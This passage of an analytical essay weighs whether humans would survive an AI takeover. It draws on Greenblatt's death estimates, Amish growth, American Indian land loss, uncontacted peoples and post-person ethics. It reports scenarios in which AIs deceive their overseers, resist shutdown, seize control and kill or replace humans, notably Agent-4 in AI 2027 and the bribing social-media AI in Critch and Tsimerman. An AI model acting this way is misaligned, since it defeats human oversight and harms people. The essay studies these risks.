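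One reader accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but reached very different figures. He put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, most of it from present or future trade with aliens. He thought developers who managed to give an AI real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. Greenblatt himself, in an earlier comment under Soares's essay, gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, but later lowered this to 20 per cent.

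The resources needed to spare humans can be estimated from physics and checked, but estimates of whether a superintelligence would have a motive to spare them rest on guesses about minds nobody has seen. People who agree about the resources can therefore differ widely on the outcome. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in the wider debate. They used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of reasoning, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom in their values.

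*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity* (Van Belle, 2026) lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, some of which would give it reason to be kind to humans. It might treat humans as it hoped its own, even more capable successors would treat it. It might also preserve an older species in case that species had qualities it could not reproduce. Van Belle is confident in both principles but says there is no empirical evidence for any item on the list. He has little confidence that an AI would feel a child's duty towards its makers, which counts against Moravec's comparison with children, but he is confident that it would put its own needs first.

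*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers the more modest reassurance that humans would not be treated like farm animals, which suffer because people get something out of them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, and so no motive to run their lives badly for profit. If it kept them at all, it could spare the resources to let them flourish within their allotment, though they would never regain power.

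### Deaths during the takeover

A machine's slight concern for people protects them much less while it is still fighting for control. If killing most of humanity would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would reduce its expected gain by 1 per cent of everything it hoped to win. That is ten million times the billionth it would give up by leaving a gap in its shell of collectors, so a machine willing to leave the gap might still refuse to spare people during the fight.

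Christiano thought a weak AI would be especially dangerous. An overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence could ignore human resistance, but a weaker AI might have to threaten people and carry out its threats, or kill them because it had no other way to stop them from resisting. If several AIs fought one another, seizing resources a few days earlier could decide the war, so none of them could risk slowing down to protect humans. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people before one succeeded. An AI might also spare some humans for a time because they were useful allies.

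He divides the expected deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed so much that it amounts to death | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting the cases of extinction |

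Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average. Expected deaths are therefore about half of humanity, or some four billion people. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the figures are most useful for showing which considerations matter most. On his estimates, humanity would probably survive in some form, but often only after a large share of people had been killed.

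### Would the survivors still be human?

An AI with a weak preference for human survival would have reason to satisfy it with as few resources as possible. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take even less, and storing them as brain emulations might use about a trillionth. He counts anyone stored this way who would not have agreed to it as dead. Even people who had agreed would no longer be baseline humans.

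The AI might also prefer a different kind of human. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes such a case in one of its two endings. An American company trains Agent-4, an AI that learns to look good to its overseers without adopting the values they intended. Agent-4 designs a successor to protect its own interests, and that successor later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The American and Chinese governments replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, believing that it will serve everyone. In 2029 people live on a luxurious basic income while robots build factories around them. In mid-2030 the new AI kills them with biological weapons because they have become too much of an obstacle.

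Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. Bioengineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in imitation offices all day, watching reports of the AI's progress and excitedly approving of everything. They exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

The reasoning behind this ending runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers reward an AI for work that people approve of, and the training leaves it with some preference connected to people, such as a liking for their approval.
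2. During training, the AI can usually get approval only by doing something that real people find useful, so the preference looks like concern for their welfare.
3. A superintelligence has many more options, and can produce the approval without the welfare.
4. Ordinary humans get bored, disagree and ask for changes, so other beings would satisfy the preference better.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue along these lines in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes one possibility in which an AI trained to win human approval discovers that it can drug people until they express happiness. In another, training leaves the AI with a stranger preference, best fulfilled by something as far from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that humans are almost never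 the most efficient solution to a problem. This would apply even to obtaining human approval.

Soares had used a gentler version of the argument against Christiano. People who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, changing nature to suit their own taste. An AI that cared a little about something like humans might likewise change them to suit its own. Soares didn't count it as survival if the AI kept only an "optimized" copy.

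Christiano's hope and the ending of *AI 2027* both assume an AI with a weak preference connected to humans, but they differ in what it prefers. Christiano hopes the AI will care whether the people now alive get what they want, which would give it no reason to replace them. In *AI 2027*, the AI wants to receive human-like approval, which gives it a strong reason to replace the people now alive.

Another comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests a norm against trampling on other beings as a third kind of preference. It would give the AI a reason to leave existing humans alone, but no motive to create more or improve them. Such a norm is harder to distort into a reason to breed humans as people bred corgis, because the AI can satisfy it completely by doing nothing to anyone. It would also give the AI little reason to help humans if they needed an artificial sun.

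Greenblatt doubts that an AI would develop very specific wishes about living humans. He accepts that training makes people unusually prominent in an AI's experience, but thinks an AI reflecting on its goals would probably settle on something more general. He puts the chance of many deaths from such wishes at about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to usually produce distorted goals, but most such goals would involve no human-like creatures. Both views therefore make altered humans unlikely, and the argument is more useful as a warning about what "caring about humans" might mean in a machine.

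### Contented survivors who are later killed

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which a superintelligence keeps humans comfortable for a while. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to show one way AI might kill everyone and to help people prevent it, and they don't present it as inevitable.

In their story, society lets highly general AI systems act freely only inside special facilities, where everyone has agreed to deal with them. Narrower systems may operate in public. One of these, which runs a social media service, worries that people might switch it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who hands over the code of a general system. The two AIs take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A significant minority of people accept them as a new government, and a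 war between supporters and opponents kills much of humanity.

The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives under the victorious AIs, and many fall in love with AI systems that the rulers deployed to placate them. Meanwhile the rulers build a robot economy that can run without people. The humans don't notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters. Once the robot economy is complete, the rulers harvest all living things, including the humans, as fuel and building material.

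Survivors can learn almost nothing about their future from being treated well, because a ruler that cared about humans would treat them well, and so would one that wanted to keep them quiet until it no longer needed them. If both would behave identically, a year of kindness should not change the humans' estimate of the danger. The people in *AI 2027* make the mistake of becoming more trusting with every week that passes without treachery. Kindness that continued after humans had become both useless and harmless would be better evidence, but by then they could do nothing if the ruler turned out not to care about them.

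The taxonomy also describes a future in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots acquire legal rights and come to outnumber human voters and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. The remaining humans protest but have neither money nor votes, and most starve. An open market deprives humans of the land they need, as it might in Hanson's economy. The moral argument for preserving them carries little political weight because they are powerless and greatly outnumbered.

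### Care, captivity and domestication

Sparrow argues that humans would be unfree under a superintelligence however well it treated them. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker party's interests, as the weaker party sees them. Citizens can live freely under a powerful democratic government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. On this view, the superintelligence dominates people in Tegmark's "protector god" and "benevolent dictator" scenarios just as it does in his "zookeeper" scenario.

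Sparrow considers a machine that is certain never to harm humans because it will never want to. He thinks people would still be subject to its whims, since it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if the machine were incapable of acting against them, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He concludes that this is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

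His standard works well as an argument against creating the situation, but it is less helpful to people already living in it because it condemns every arrangement in which a stronger party protects a residual population. Many people would rather be a happy pet than dead, and would also see large differences between owners. Three narrower tests show those differences: whether humans can refuse what the stronger party does to them, whether they can leave, and whether they can change the terms.

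Care passes at least some of these tests. A hospital patient depends on people who know far more than she does, but she can decline treatment, go home or complain to a court. A small child can do none of this, but courts can step in on its behalf and it will grow up. A residual population would never outgrow its dependence, and under a single superintelligence no court could overrule its guardian. The libertarian utopia comes closest to care, since an owner can refuse to sell and can deal with several powerful neighbours. Moravec's escape clause lets people leave, but only if they give up their income, their vote and their home on Earth.

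People in captivity fail all three tests and know it. The zookeeper's humans lament their fate because they still want something else. The protector god's humans can refuse many things in daily life, but they can't change an arrangement that the AI hides from them. Under a benevolent dictator, much would depend on whether the strict rules included a right to leave and whether people had anywhere to go.

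Domestication changes people until they no longer wish to refuse. The creatures in *AI 2027* would presumably report satisfaction in any survey, but their maker designed them to approve, so their consent shows only that the design worked. A fairer test would be whether the original humans, properly informed and free to say no, would have agreed to become such creatures or be replaced by them. Greenblatt applies a similar test when he counts as dead anyone whom an AI rewires without their informed consent.

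Captivity can turn into domestication without genetic engineering. Sparrow expects people who live at a machine's mercy to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and the survivors Critch and Tsimerman describe grow attached to the systems that keep them quiet. Over several generations, parents might teach their children not to ask for things that annoyed the machine, and the children might sincerely stop wanting them. A right to refuse or to leave would slow this process only while the machine honoured it. Peoples living under stronger states already know this problem well.

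## Holdout communities and reservations that already exist

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the far future, expects some people to refuse enhancement on principle even if it becomes as cheap and common as mobile phones. In an essay for The Conversation, he predicts that the most enhanced people will become one or more posthuman species over many generations or upgrades, and that those who refuse will become a species of their own and call themselves the "real humans". These holdouts, unlike most of Silver's Naturals, stay unmodified by choice.

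Sandberg thinks most minds will eventually be software, which needs far less energy and matter than a human body. In his picture of the year one million, trillions of artificial minds run in the Sahara and in orbit around the Sun. A human population smaller than today's lives on an Earth that has largely returned to wilderness. He compares these humans to the Amish, who reject much modern technology and whom Moravec also mentioned. The surrounding United States makes the Amish way of life possible and protects it, and Sandberg suggests that unseen machines could do the same for a future village.

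His forecast depends on posthumans keeping their side of the arrangement. He thinks that if biological humans survive the dangers they already face but die out later, the most likely cause will be a lack of "respect, tolerance and binding contracts" between them and posthumans. Stronger societies have made similar promises to weaker ones before. The Amish have flourished under them, but American Indian tribes lost most of the land the United States had set aside for them.

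### How fast the Amish are growing

According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), about 421,200 Amish lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Hardly any outsiders join. The population grows because families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults.

The college puts the doubling time at about 20 years. *How Do I Count Thee?*, a journal article on Amish growth, applied the same measure to settlements, households, church districts and ordained men, and most of the results fell within a few years of that figure. A population that starts at *P*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *T* years will reach this size after *t* years:

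*P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

A population of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years would grow to 12.8 million in a century and about 410 million in two centuries, more than the present population of the United States.

Growth must slow well before then, and may already be slowing. The increase since 2017 implies a doubling time of about 22 years, while last year's increase of 2.5 per cent implies 28. If the doubling time stayed at 28 years, 400,000 people would become about 4.8 million in a century. But a single year's estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially as the number of church districts rose by 5.5 per cent in the same year.

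Whether a holdout community grows depends largely on how many children each couple has, *c*, and what fraction of them stay, *r*. If we ignore early deaths and people who never have children, the population is multiplied by *cr*/2 each generation. For the Amish this is 5 × 0.85 / 2, or about 2.1. With five children per couple, the community would shrink only if fewer than 40 per cent of the children stayed. With two children per couple, losing 15 per cent in each generation would leave only a fifth of the original population after ten generations.

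Sandberg's human population would therefore stay small only if holdouts had few children or lost many of them to the posthuman world. Many children could quite possibly leave. A holdout's child might gain several centuries of life and a far better mind, much more than the car, telephone and wider choice of jobs that an Amish teenager gains by leaving. The share who stayed would probably be lower than the Amish rate of 85 per cent.

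A community that keeps growing also needs more land. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly to find fertile farmland at reasonable prices, and no existing settlement dissolved. They are spreading well beyond their old centres in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana. Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) shows that settlements increased from 42 to 69 in Missouri, 42 to 59 in Kentucky and 7 to 16 in Montana.

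Amish families can do this because they earn money and buy farms from willing sellers, but holdouts on a reservation with fixed borders could not. If every family started with 80 acres and the number of families grew 32-fold in a century, each would end up with 2.5 acres. The protector would then have to enlarge the reservation, limit births or send people away, even if it had kept every promise and wished the humans well.

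### The exemption the Amish won in 1972

Amish communities also needed the surrounding society to excuse them from some of its laws. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers in Green County kept their 14- and 15-year-old children at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined them $5 each. The fathers accepted eight years of schooling because children needed to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders. But they believed that high school taught competition and worldly success, and that sending their children there would endanger the whole family's salvation. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community as it then existed.

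In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Amish fathers. It held that only a public interest "of the highest order" could outweigh a genuine claim to religious freedom, and that Wisconsin had not shown what one or two more years of school would achieve for children preparing for Amish life. The justices relied heavily on the community's record. The Amish had lived by the same beliefs for almost three centuries, obeyed the law and refused welfare payments, and Congress had already excused them from social security taxes.

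The exemption also had little effect on Wisconsin, where a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the ruling, wrote that he would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had rejected schooling altogether.

This reasoning would leave many holdouts without protection. The Court distinguished the Amish from Henry David Thoreau, the writer who withdrew to Walden Pond. Thoreau's choice was "philosophical and personal", so constitutional religious freedom would not have covered it. Someone who refused a brain implant out of religious duty might win an exemption, but someone who simply preferred to remain human would not. Moravec's pensioners would face a further difficulty, because the Court took Amish self-sufficiency as evidence that the exemption harmed nobody else. People who live entirely on taxes from machines could not offer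 that evidence.

Another of the Court's arguments might help unmodified humans more. The Court refused to assume that the majority was right and the Amish were wrong, and it noted that medieval monks who isolated themselves from the world had preserved some of its important values. Posthumans who were unsure of their own values could preserve holdout communities for the same reason.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified. Frieda Yoder, aged 15, had said that her own religion kept her from high school, so Douglas agreed that the state could not punish her father. He wanted new hearings for the other two children. He wrote that a child might hope to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that leaving school at 14 could rule out those careers permanently. He cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 per cent of its members,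 and reports of losses of up to 50 per cent elsewhere.

Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the case suggested the children disagreed with their parents. White conceded that many young Amish do leave, but thought Wisconsin had not shown that they would be unable to catch up later. A holdout's child might be unable to catch up if an enhancement works only before birth, when the child cannot be consulted.

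Douglas also objected to the Court's praise for Amish good behaviour, arguing that a religion is a religion whatever its members' criminal records. A residual population protected for being quiet, useful and admirable could lose that protection by becoming a nuisance, because it would depend on conduct in a way that a right belonging to everyone does not.

### How American Indians lost guaranteed land

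American Indian reservations came out of conquest and treaties, and the federal government guaranteed them. In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, also called the Dawes Act, which let the president divide a reservation into plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, for individuals and families. The government could then buy the "surplus" land and sell it to settlers. It held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the holders could use the land but needed official approval to sell or lease it. After that, they would own the plot outright and could sell it to anyone.

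Indian land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives 52 million acres for 1934, which is more consistent with the loss of just over 86 million acres reported in the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. By either figure, more than 60 per cent of the land passed to others, mostly through sales, taxes and acts of Congress.

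The so-called surplus made up 60 million acres of the loss, and officials often put the most productive land in that category. Congress then weakened the protection of the plots that families had kept:

- From 1902, heirs could sell land they had inherited while it was still in trust.
- From 1906, the secretary of the interior could declare owners "competent" and end the trust early, without their consent or even their knowledge. The land then became taxable, and many owners lost it at auction over taxes they did not know they owed.
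- From 1908, the secretary could sell a dead owner's plot if he judged the heirs incompetent.

The foundation attributes the loss of another 27 million acres to these changes. Other families sold when the 25 years ended because they had no other way to support themselves. The government had expected them to farm but gave them no equipment or training, and much of the land was unsuitable. EBSCO reports that by 1934, two-thirds of American Indians had no land or too little to live on. A highly critical government report had appeared in 1928, and Congress ended allotment in 1934.

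Some supporters of the policy wanted the land for settlers, railways and mines. Others sincerely believed that private property would help Indians prosper as farmers. FEMA's training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* notes that the law's sponsors had not anticipated how Indian life would deteriorate. A protector can therefore do great damage if it is mistaken about what is good for the people it protects.

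Allotment also exposes a weakness in Hanson's hope that humans could live securely on their own property. Individual owners can sell their land, fall behind on taxes or leave it to heirs who sell it, and the stronger society ends up with the land even if every transfer is legal. Land that a tribe holds in common is harder to lose in these ways, but someone must have the authority to forbid sales. Under American law that has largely been the federal government, which the foundation calls a "distant and paternalistic landlord". Humans who wanted protection from their own bad decisions about land would likewise have to accept an authority with power over it.

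### The Black Hills judgment

The Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868 was an unusually clear contract. The United States promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of roughly half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, which are sacred to them. In exchange, the Sioux would stop attacking railways and settlers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *When $1 billion isn't enough* recounts. Any later surrender of land would need the signatures of three-quarters of adult Sioux men.

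Six years later, an army expedition found gold in the hills. In 1876, after the Sioux and their allies had defeated American troops at the Little Bighorn, Congress cut off food rations to the Sioux to make them give up the hills. In 1877, it took the land by statute without the required signatures.

The Sioux began their lawsuit in 1923 and won it in the Supreme Court in 1980. *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians Revisited* (Pommersheim and Drapeaux, 2025) blames part of the delay on poor legal representation. The Court ruled 8–1 that the government owed compensation, and endorsed a lower court's description of the affair as probably the most "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" in American history. It upheld an award of $17.5 million for the land plus 5 per cent simple annual interest since the seizure, for a total of about $105 million. If the interest had compounded yearly,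 the total would have been about $2.7 billion.

The Court did not return the land, and the Sioux have refused the money ever since because accepting it would end their claim to the hills. The government invested the award for them, and *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports speculation that it is now worth more than $1 billion. Officials keep the balance secret and argue, according to ICT's *Black Hills still not for sale*, that publishing it would put pressure on the tribes to pay the money out. In 2012 Sioux tribes bought back 1,900 acres around a sacred site, about one acre in every 2,000 of the disputed territory.

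The treaty bound the United States in the sense that its courts recognised the wrong and set compensation a century after the seizure. Sandberg's "binding contracts" would need to do more for a residual population, because money would be a poor substitute for a habitable planet.

### Peoples who live in isolation

At least 196 Indigenous peoples or groups in ten countries avoid contact with outsiders, 124 of them in Brazil, according to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by Survival International, which campaigns for their rights. These peoples know that outsiders exist and have chosen to stay away, often because of past violent encounters.

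Even well-meaning contact can be deadly, because isolated peoples lack immunity to common diseases. Survival International writes that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. Its *Uncontacted Peoples* reports that more than half of the Nahua in Peru died after oil exploration on their land in the early 1980s.

Brazil used to send expeditions to befriend isolated groups and settle them. Since 1987 its agency for Indigenous affairs has instead tried to leave them alone unless they seek contact or face an emergency. Officials locate the groups, watch the forest from the air and from guard posts, and restrict entry to the land.

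India has protected tribal reserves in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands by law since 1956. Its officials still took gifts to the people of North Sentinel Island for decades, but they stopped in the 1990s, and patrols now keep boats away. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to reach them. The police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there but took no action against the islanders. Latin America Bureau's *Profit seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* links the killing to growing pressure on the world's forests.

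These policies require nothing from the people they protect. The Sentinelese don't have to be productive, obey Indian law or justify their religion in court. Survival International argues that international law goes further and rules out any development on isolated peoples' land, because development requires their informed consent and nobody can ask them for it. A posthuman society that followed this rule would leave its holdouts alone by default.

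The rule has not kept outsiders away. Survival International finds that resource extraction and other business activities threaten 96 per cent of the groups. Many face several dangers at once:

| Threat | Groups affected |
|---|---|
| Logging | Nearly 65% |
| Mining | More than 40% |
| Drug-trafficking gangs | More than 30% |
| Agribusiness | More than 20% |
| Government-backed infrastructure | At least 38 groups, or 19% |
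| Missionaries | More than one in six |

The report concludes that almost half of the uncontacted groups could be wiped out within ten years. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said he lacked the information to endorse this estimate but agreed that the situation was at a tipping point. The report's list of threats is firmer evidence than the ten-year figure, which is a campaigning organisation's estimate about people whom hardly anyone has met.

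Some threats come from the governments that protect these groups. India plans a large industrial port on Great Nicobar, home to the Shompen, most of whom live without contact. In Brazil, government-backed dams, roads and railways endanger at least 28 groups.

### What protected these groups, and what broke the protection

Courts protected the weaker side best when the stronger side had little to give up. Wisconsin gave up a year or two of schooling for a few hundred children. Returning the Black Hills would have meant giving up towns, mines and Mount Rushmore, and the Sioux were offered money instead of the land.

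A legislature can also try to bypass a court ruling. In December 2026 the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes of Idaho were fighting a land exchange that would let Simplot, a large agricultural company, store more phosphate waste near Pocatello. Courts had blocked the exchange because the tribes have treaty rights to the land, but it reappeared in a military budget bill, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho's Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026).

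Allies inside the stronger society helped the Amish considerably. Seventh-day Adventists, Mennonites and two Jewish organisations submitted arguments to the U.S. Supreme Court on their behalf. A ruling against the Amish might have endangered these groups' own religious practices. This supports Hanson's view that a weak group is safer when stronger parties depend on the same rule. Holdouts would therefore do well to share a legal right with some posthuman minority instead of relying on a special law for baseline humans.

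Isolated peoples have allies too. In the eastern Amazon, Guajajara volunteers guard the forest they share with the uncontacted Awá. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, nickel companies are mining the forest of the Hongana Manyawa, about 500 of whom live without contact. One major partner withdrew from the mining plans after protests by relatives of the uncontacted group and a campaign abroad. But isolated people can't help their allies in return or reward a politician. Critics point out in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* that they don't vote, and that their land often contains timber, minerals or oil that other people want.

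Remoteness and poor land also protected people, but only until someone found a use for the place. The treaty of 1868 kept most settlers out of the Black Hills for six years, and then the gold rush began. Halmahera's forest became valuable when companies wanted its nickel. North Sentinel is small and has no known minerals, so India probably gives up much less by leaving the people there alone than it would by sparing the Shompen's larger island.

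De Camp's humans were in the same position before the loggers found their pine. Today, a mountain or forest can remain worthless for centuries because people lack the means to exploit it. A sufficiently advanced machine economy could use almost any rock or sunlight, so there may be no unwanted land left.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All of these groups belong to the same species as their stronger neighbours. Amish children who left the church could become ordinary Americans, and Sioux lawyers could argue in American courts. Campaigners could appeal to a common humanity, although this did little to prevent allotment. Baseline humans probably could not join posthuman society without ceasing to be baseline.

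Intermarriage gave families relatives on both sides and a personal reason to prevent cruelty. A tribe could also lose land through intermarriage, because even after 1934 a plot lost its trust status when a non-Indian heir inherited it. Human holdouts would presumably have enhanced relatives for a few generations. After that, the two groups might have become separate species, or the posthumans might be software with no family ties to humans.

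The weaker groups also had something to offer. The Supreme Court observed that Amish reliability and dedication to work would find "ready markets", and their neighbours can buy their produce and furniture. The settlers who moved onto Indian land, by contrast, mostly wanted the land without the people, and the stronger society took the most in that case. In Hanson's economy, a machine could do any human's job for less. Three cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern is a bad sign for humans who own land that machines could use and whose labour is no longer needed.

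The gap in ability between these groups and the states around them is also far smaller than the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be. The United States offered the Sioux the 1868 treaty after losing a war to them over a road through their hunting grounds. Even the Sentinelese can keep strangers off a beach with arrows. Humans could not inflict a comparable defeat on a superintelligence, so they could not win a treaty by force or punish anyone for breaking it.

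Unmodified humans may be easier to protect than today's isolated peoples. Brazil often fails to protect such peoples because it can't keep every logger, miner and drug gang out of a vast forest. A superintelligence could probably guard every metre of a human reservation with little effort, so intruders would pose little danger to the residents. The much greater danger would be that the guardian changes its mind, as Congress did with the Sioux when it learned about the gold in the Black Hills.

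## Whether successors would have higher moral status than humans

A guardian that changed its mind about protecting a human reservation would plainly do wrong if it and the humans were moral equals, but its obligations are less clear if its own kind had higher moral status. A being's moral status is how much its interests or rights matter for its own sake, and most people think a person has higher status than a rat. Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have higher moral status than a person. They call such a being a "post-person" and ordinary persons "mere persons".

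Posthumans have far greater abilities than humans, but this doesn't necessarily give them higher moral status. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, distinguishes "radically enhanced persons", who have greater abilities, from "post-persons", who have higher moral status.

Suppose an engineered woman who could live another thousand years is dying, and her doctors can save her only with an organ from one particular baseline human. He is 40, the operation would kill him, and he refuses. May the doctors kill him? In a milder version, both are dying of the same disease and the doctors have one dose of the cure. Many people who would never allow the killing might still let the doctors choose who gets the dose.

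### One threshold for all persons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan began the debate with *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold, so someone who reasons brilliantly has no higher moral status than someone who reasons just well enough to count as a person. A voting age works similarly, since a citizen of 60 has no more votes than a citizen of 18. In the version he favours, which descends from Immanuel Kant, a person is someone who can give reasons, respond to them and hold others accountable.

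Buchanan calls the result the moral equality assumption, which holds that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and few conclude that the best reasoners may use everyone else. Nicholas Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* quotes Buchanan's view that increasing these abilities would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". On this view, the doctors may not kill the man for his organ, and the woman's status does not give her a better claim to the single dose.

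The threshold view has difficulty explaining why the threshold falls where it does. Kirby (2024) points out in *The Problem of Basic Equality* that something must explain why all or nearly all humans are one another's equals but not the equals of other beings. Philosophers have not agreed on an explanation, and without one it is hard to be sure that there is only one threshold.

### DeGrazia's second threshold

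The philosopher David DeGrazia replied to Buchanan by describing beings who might deserve the name "post-persons". They easily learn ten or twelve languages, notice their own biases, and judge correctly under pressure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a mental disorder. They would see humans as moral agents who can't be relied on to do the right thing.

Buchanan could say that humans are still accountable, even if they are less reliable. DeGrazia answers that accountability comes in degrees. People expect a trained dog not to bite visitors, and a small child not to hit other children, although neither is a full moral agent. If a dog's very limited accountability justifies giving it a lower status than a person, post-persons could reason the same way about humans. Anyone who believes in a threshold between animals and persons therefore can't rule out another between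 persons and post-persons.

Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, replied that DeGrazia's beings would be more admirable than humans but would not have higher status. He held that not even the cleverest dog is accountable for reasons to any degree. He also argued that DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If status rises with every improvement in accountability, there is no threshold, and the more accountable of any two people has higher status. If there is a second threshold, DeGrazia must explain where it lies.

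Buchanan is probably right about the dog, which may be responding to training rather than to a reason. The child is a harder case for him because children become accountable gradually. He can accept some borderline cases, but then he can't locate his own threshold exactly either, so his demand that DeGrazia locate one is less damaging than it first appears. DeGrazia still has to show that being much better at something humans already do could matter as much as being able to do it at all.

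### Equal status and unequal interests

DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up levels of moral status. On his interests view, every being that can feel has the same status, and differences in treatment come from differences in what each has at stake. Suppose four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Most people would sacrifice the dog. The interests view can support that choice without ranking dogs below people, because the dog would lose less by dying.

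The same reasoning favours the engineered woman. If both patients need the single dose, she stands to lose a thousand years and the man perhaps forty, so she has the stronger claim. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, has pointed out that humans might be no better off under this view than if post-persons outranked them, since the enhanced would have more and stronger interests and would be owed more for that reason. (Super-beneficiaries, who get far more wellbeing than humans from each unit of resources, raise the same problem for the division of wealth.)

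On the interests view, the doctors may kill the man if morality consists only of adding up interests, because a thousand years outweigh forty. But DeGrazia also accepts a principle of respect for the choices of beings who can decide for themselves, and this man has refused. The objection to killing him would have to rest on that principle, because his equal status would not be enough. A residual population that won agreement on equal status would therefore still need a rule against sacrificing individuals for a larger total benefit.

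### McMahan on cognitive disability and degrees of protection

McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) approaches the question by considering people whose mental capacities have always been, and will remain, no higher than those of the most intelligent animals. Almost everyone believes it would be wrong to kill such a person for organs, even to save several lives. Yet most people would accept killing a chimpanzee to save one human. McMahan knows of no satisfactory way to reconcile these beliefs.

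If mental capacity determines moral status, it is hard to explain why a person with a severe cognitive disability ranks above a chimpanzee. Being human would explain it, but McMahan thinks most people already reject that basis when they allow experiments on human embryos. Basing status on species could also work against unmodified humans, since enhanced people might belong to another species and claim a higher status for it.

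The moral status of people with severe cognitive disabilities could nevertheless support an argument for equality with the enhanced. If they have the same status as other humans despite a vast difference in capacity, a similar difference between ordinary humans and the enhanced need not matter either. McMahan recognizes the reverse argument, that anyone who finds it plausible that greatly enhanced beings would have stronger protection has reason to think mental capacity determines status. The man in the hospital therefore has an interest in how his society treats its most disabled members, because the principle that protects them would also protect him.

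McMahan then asks what stronger protection could mean if persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them to benefit others. He answers that hardly anyone believes in absolute inviolability, since most people would allow killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others. He supposes, for illustration, that the number is about 1,000. It might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 950 or 900 "supra-persons", his term for post-persons. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

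McMahan gives no formula, but a simple one helps to interpret his numbers. If the life of one post-person counts as much as *w* ordinary lives, the number of post-persons whose rescue would justify killing one ordinary person is:

*n* = 1,000 / *w*

| Weight of one post-person (*w*) | Post-persons saved to justify killing one ordinary person | Ordinary persons saved to justify killing one post-person |
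|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | About 909 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

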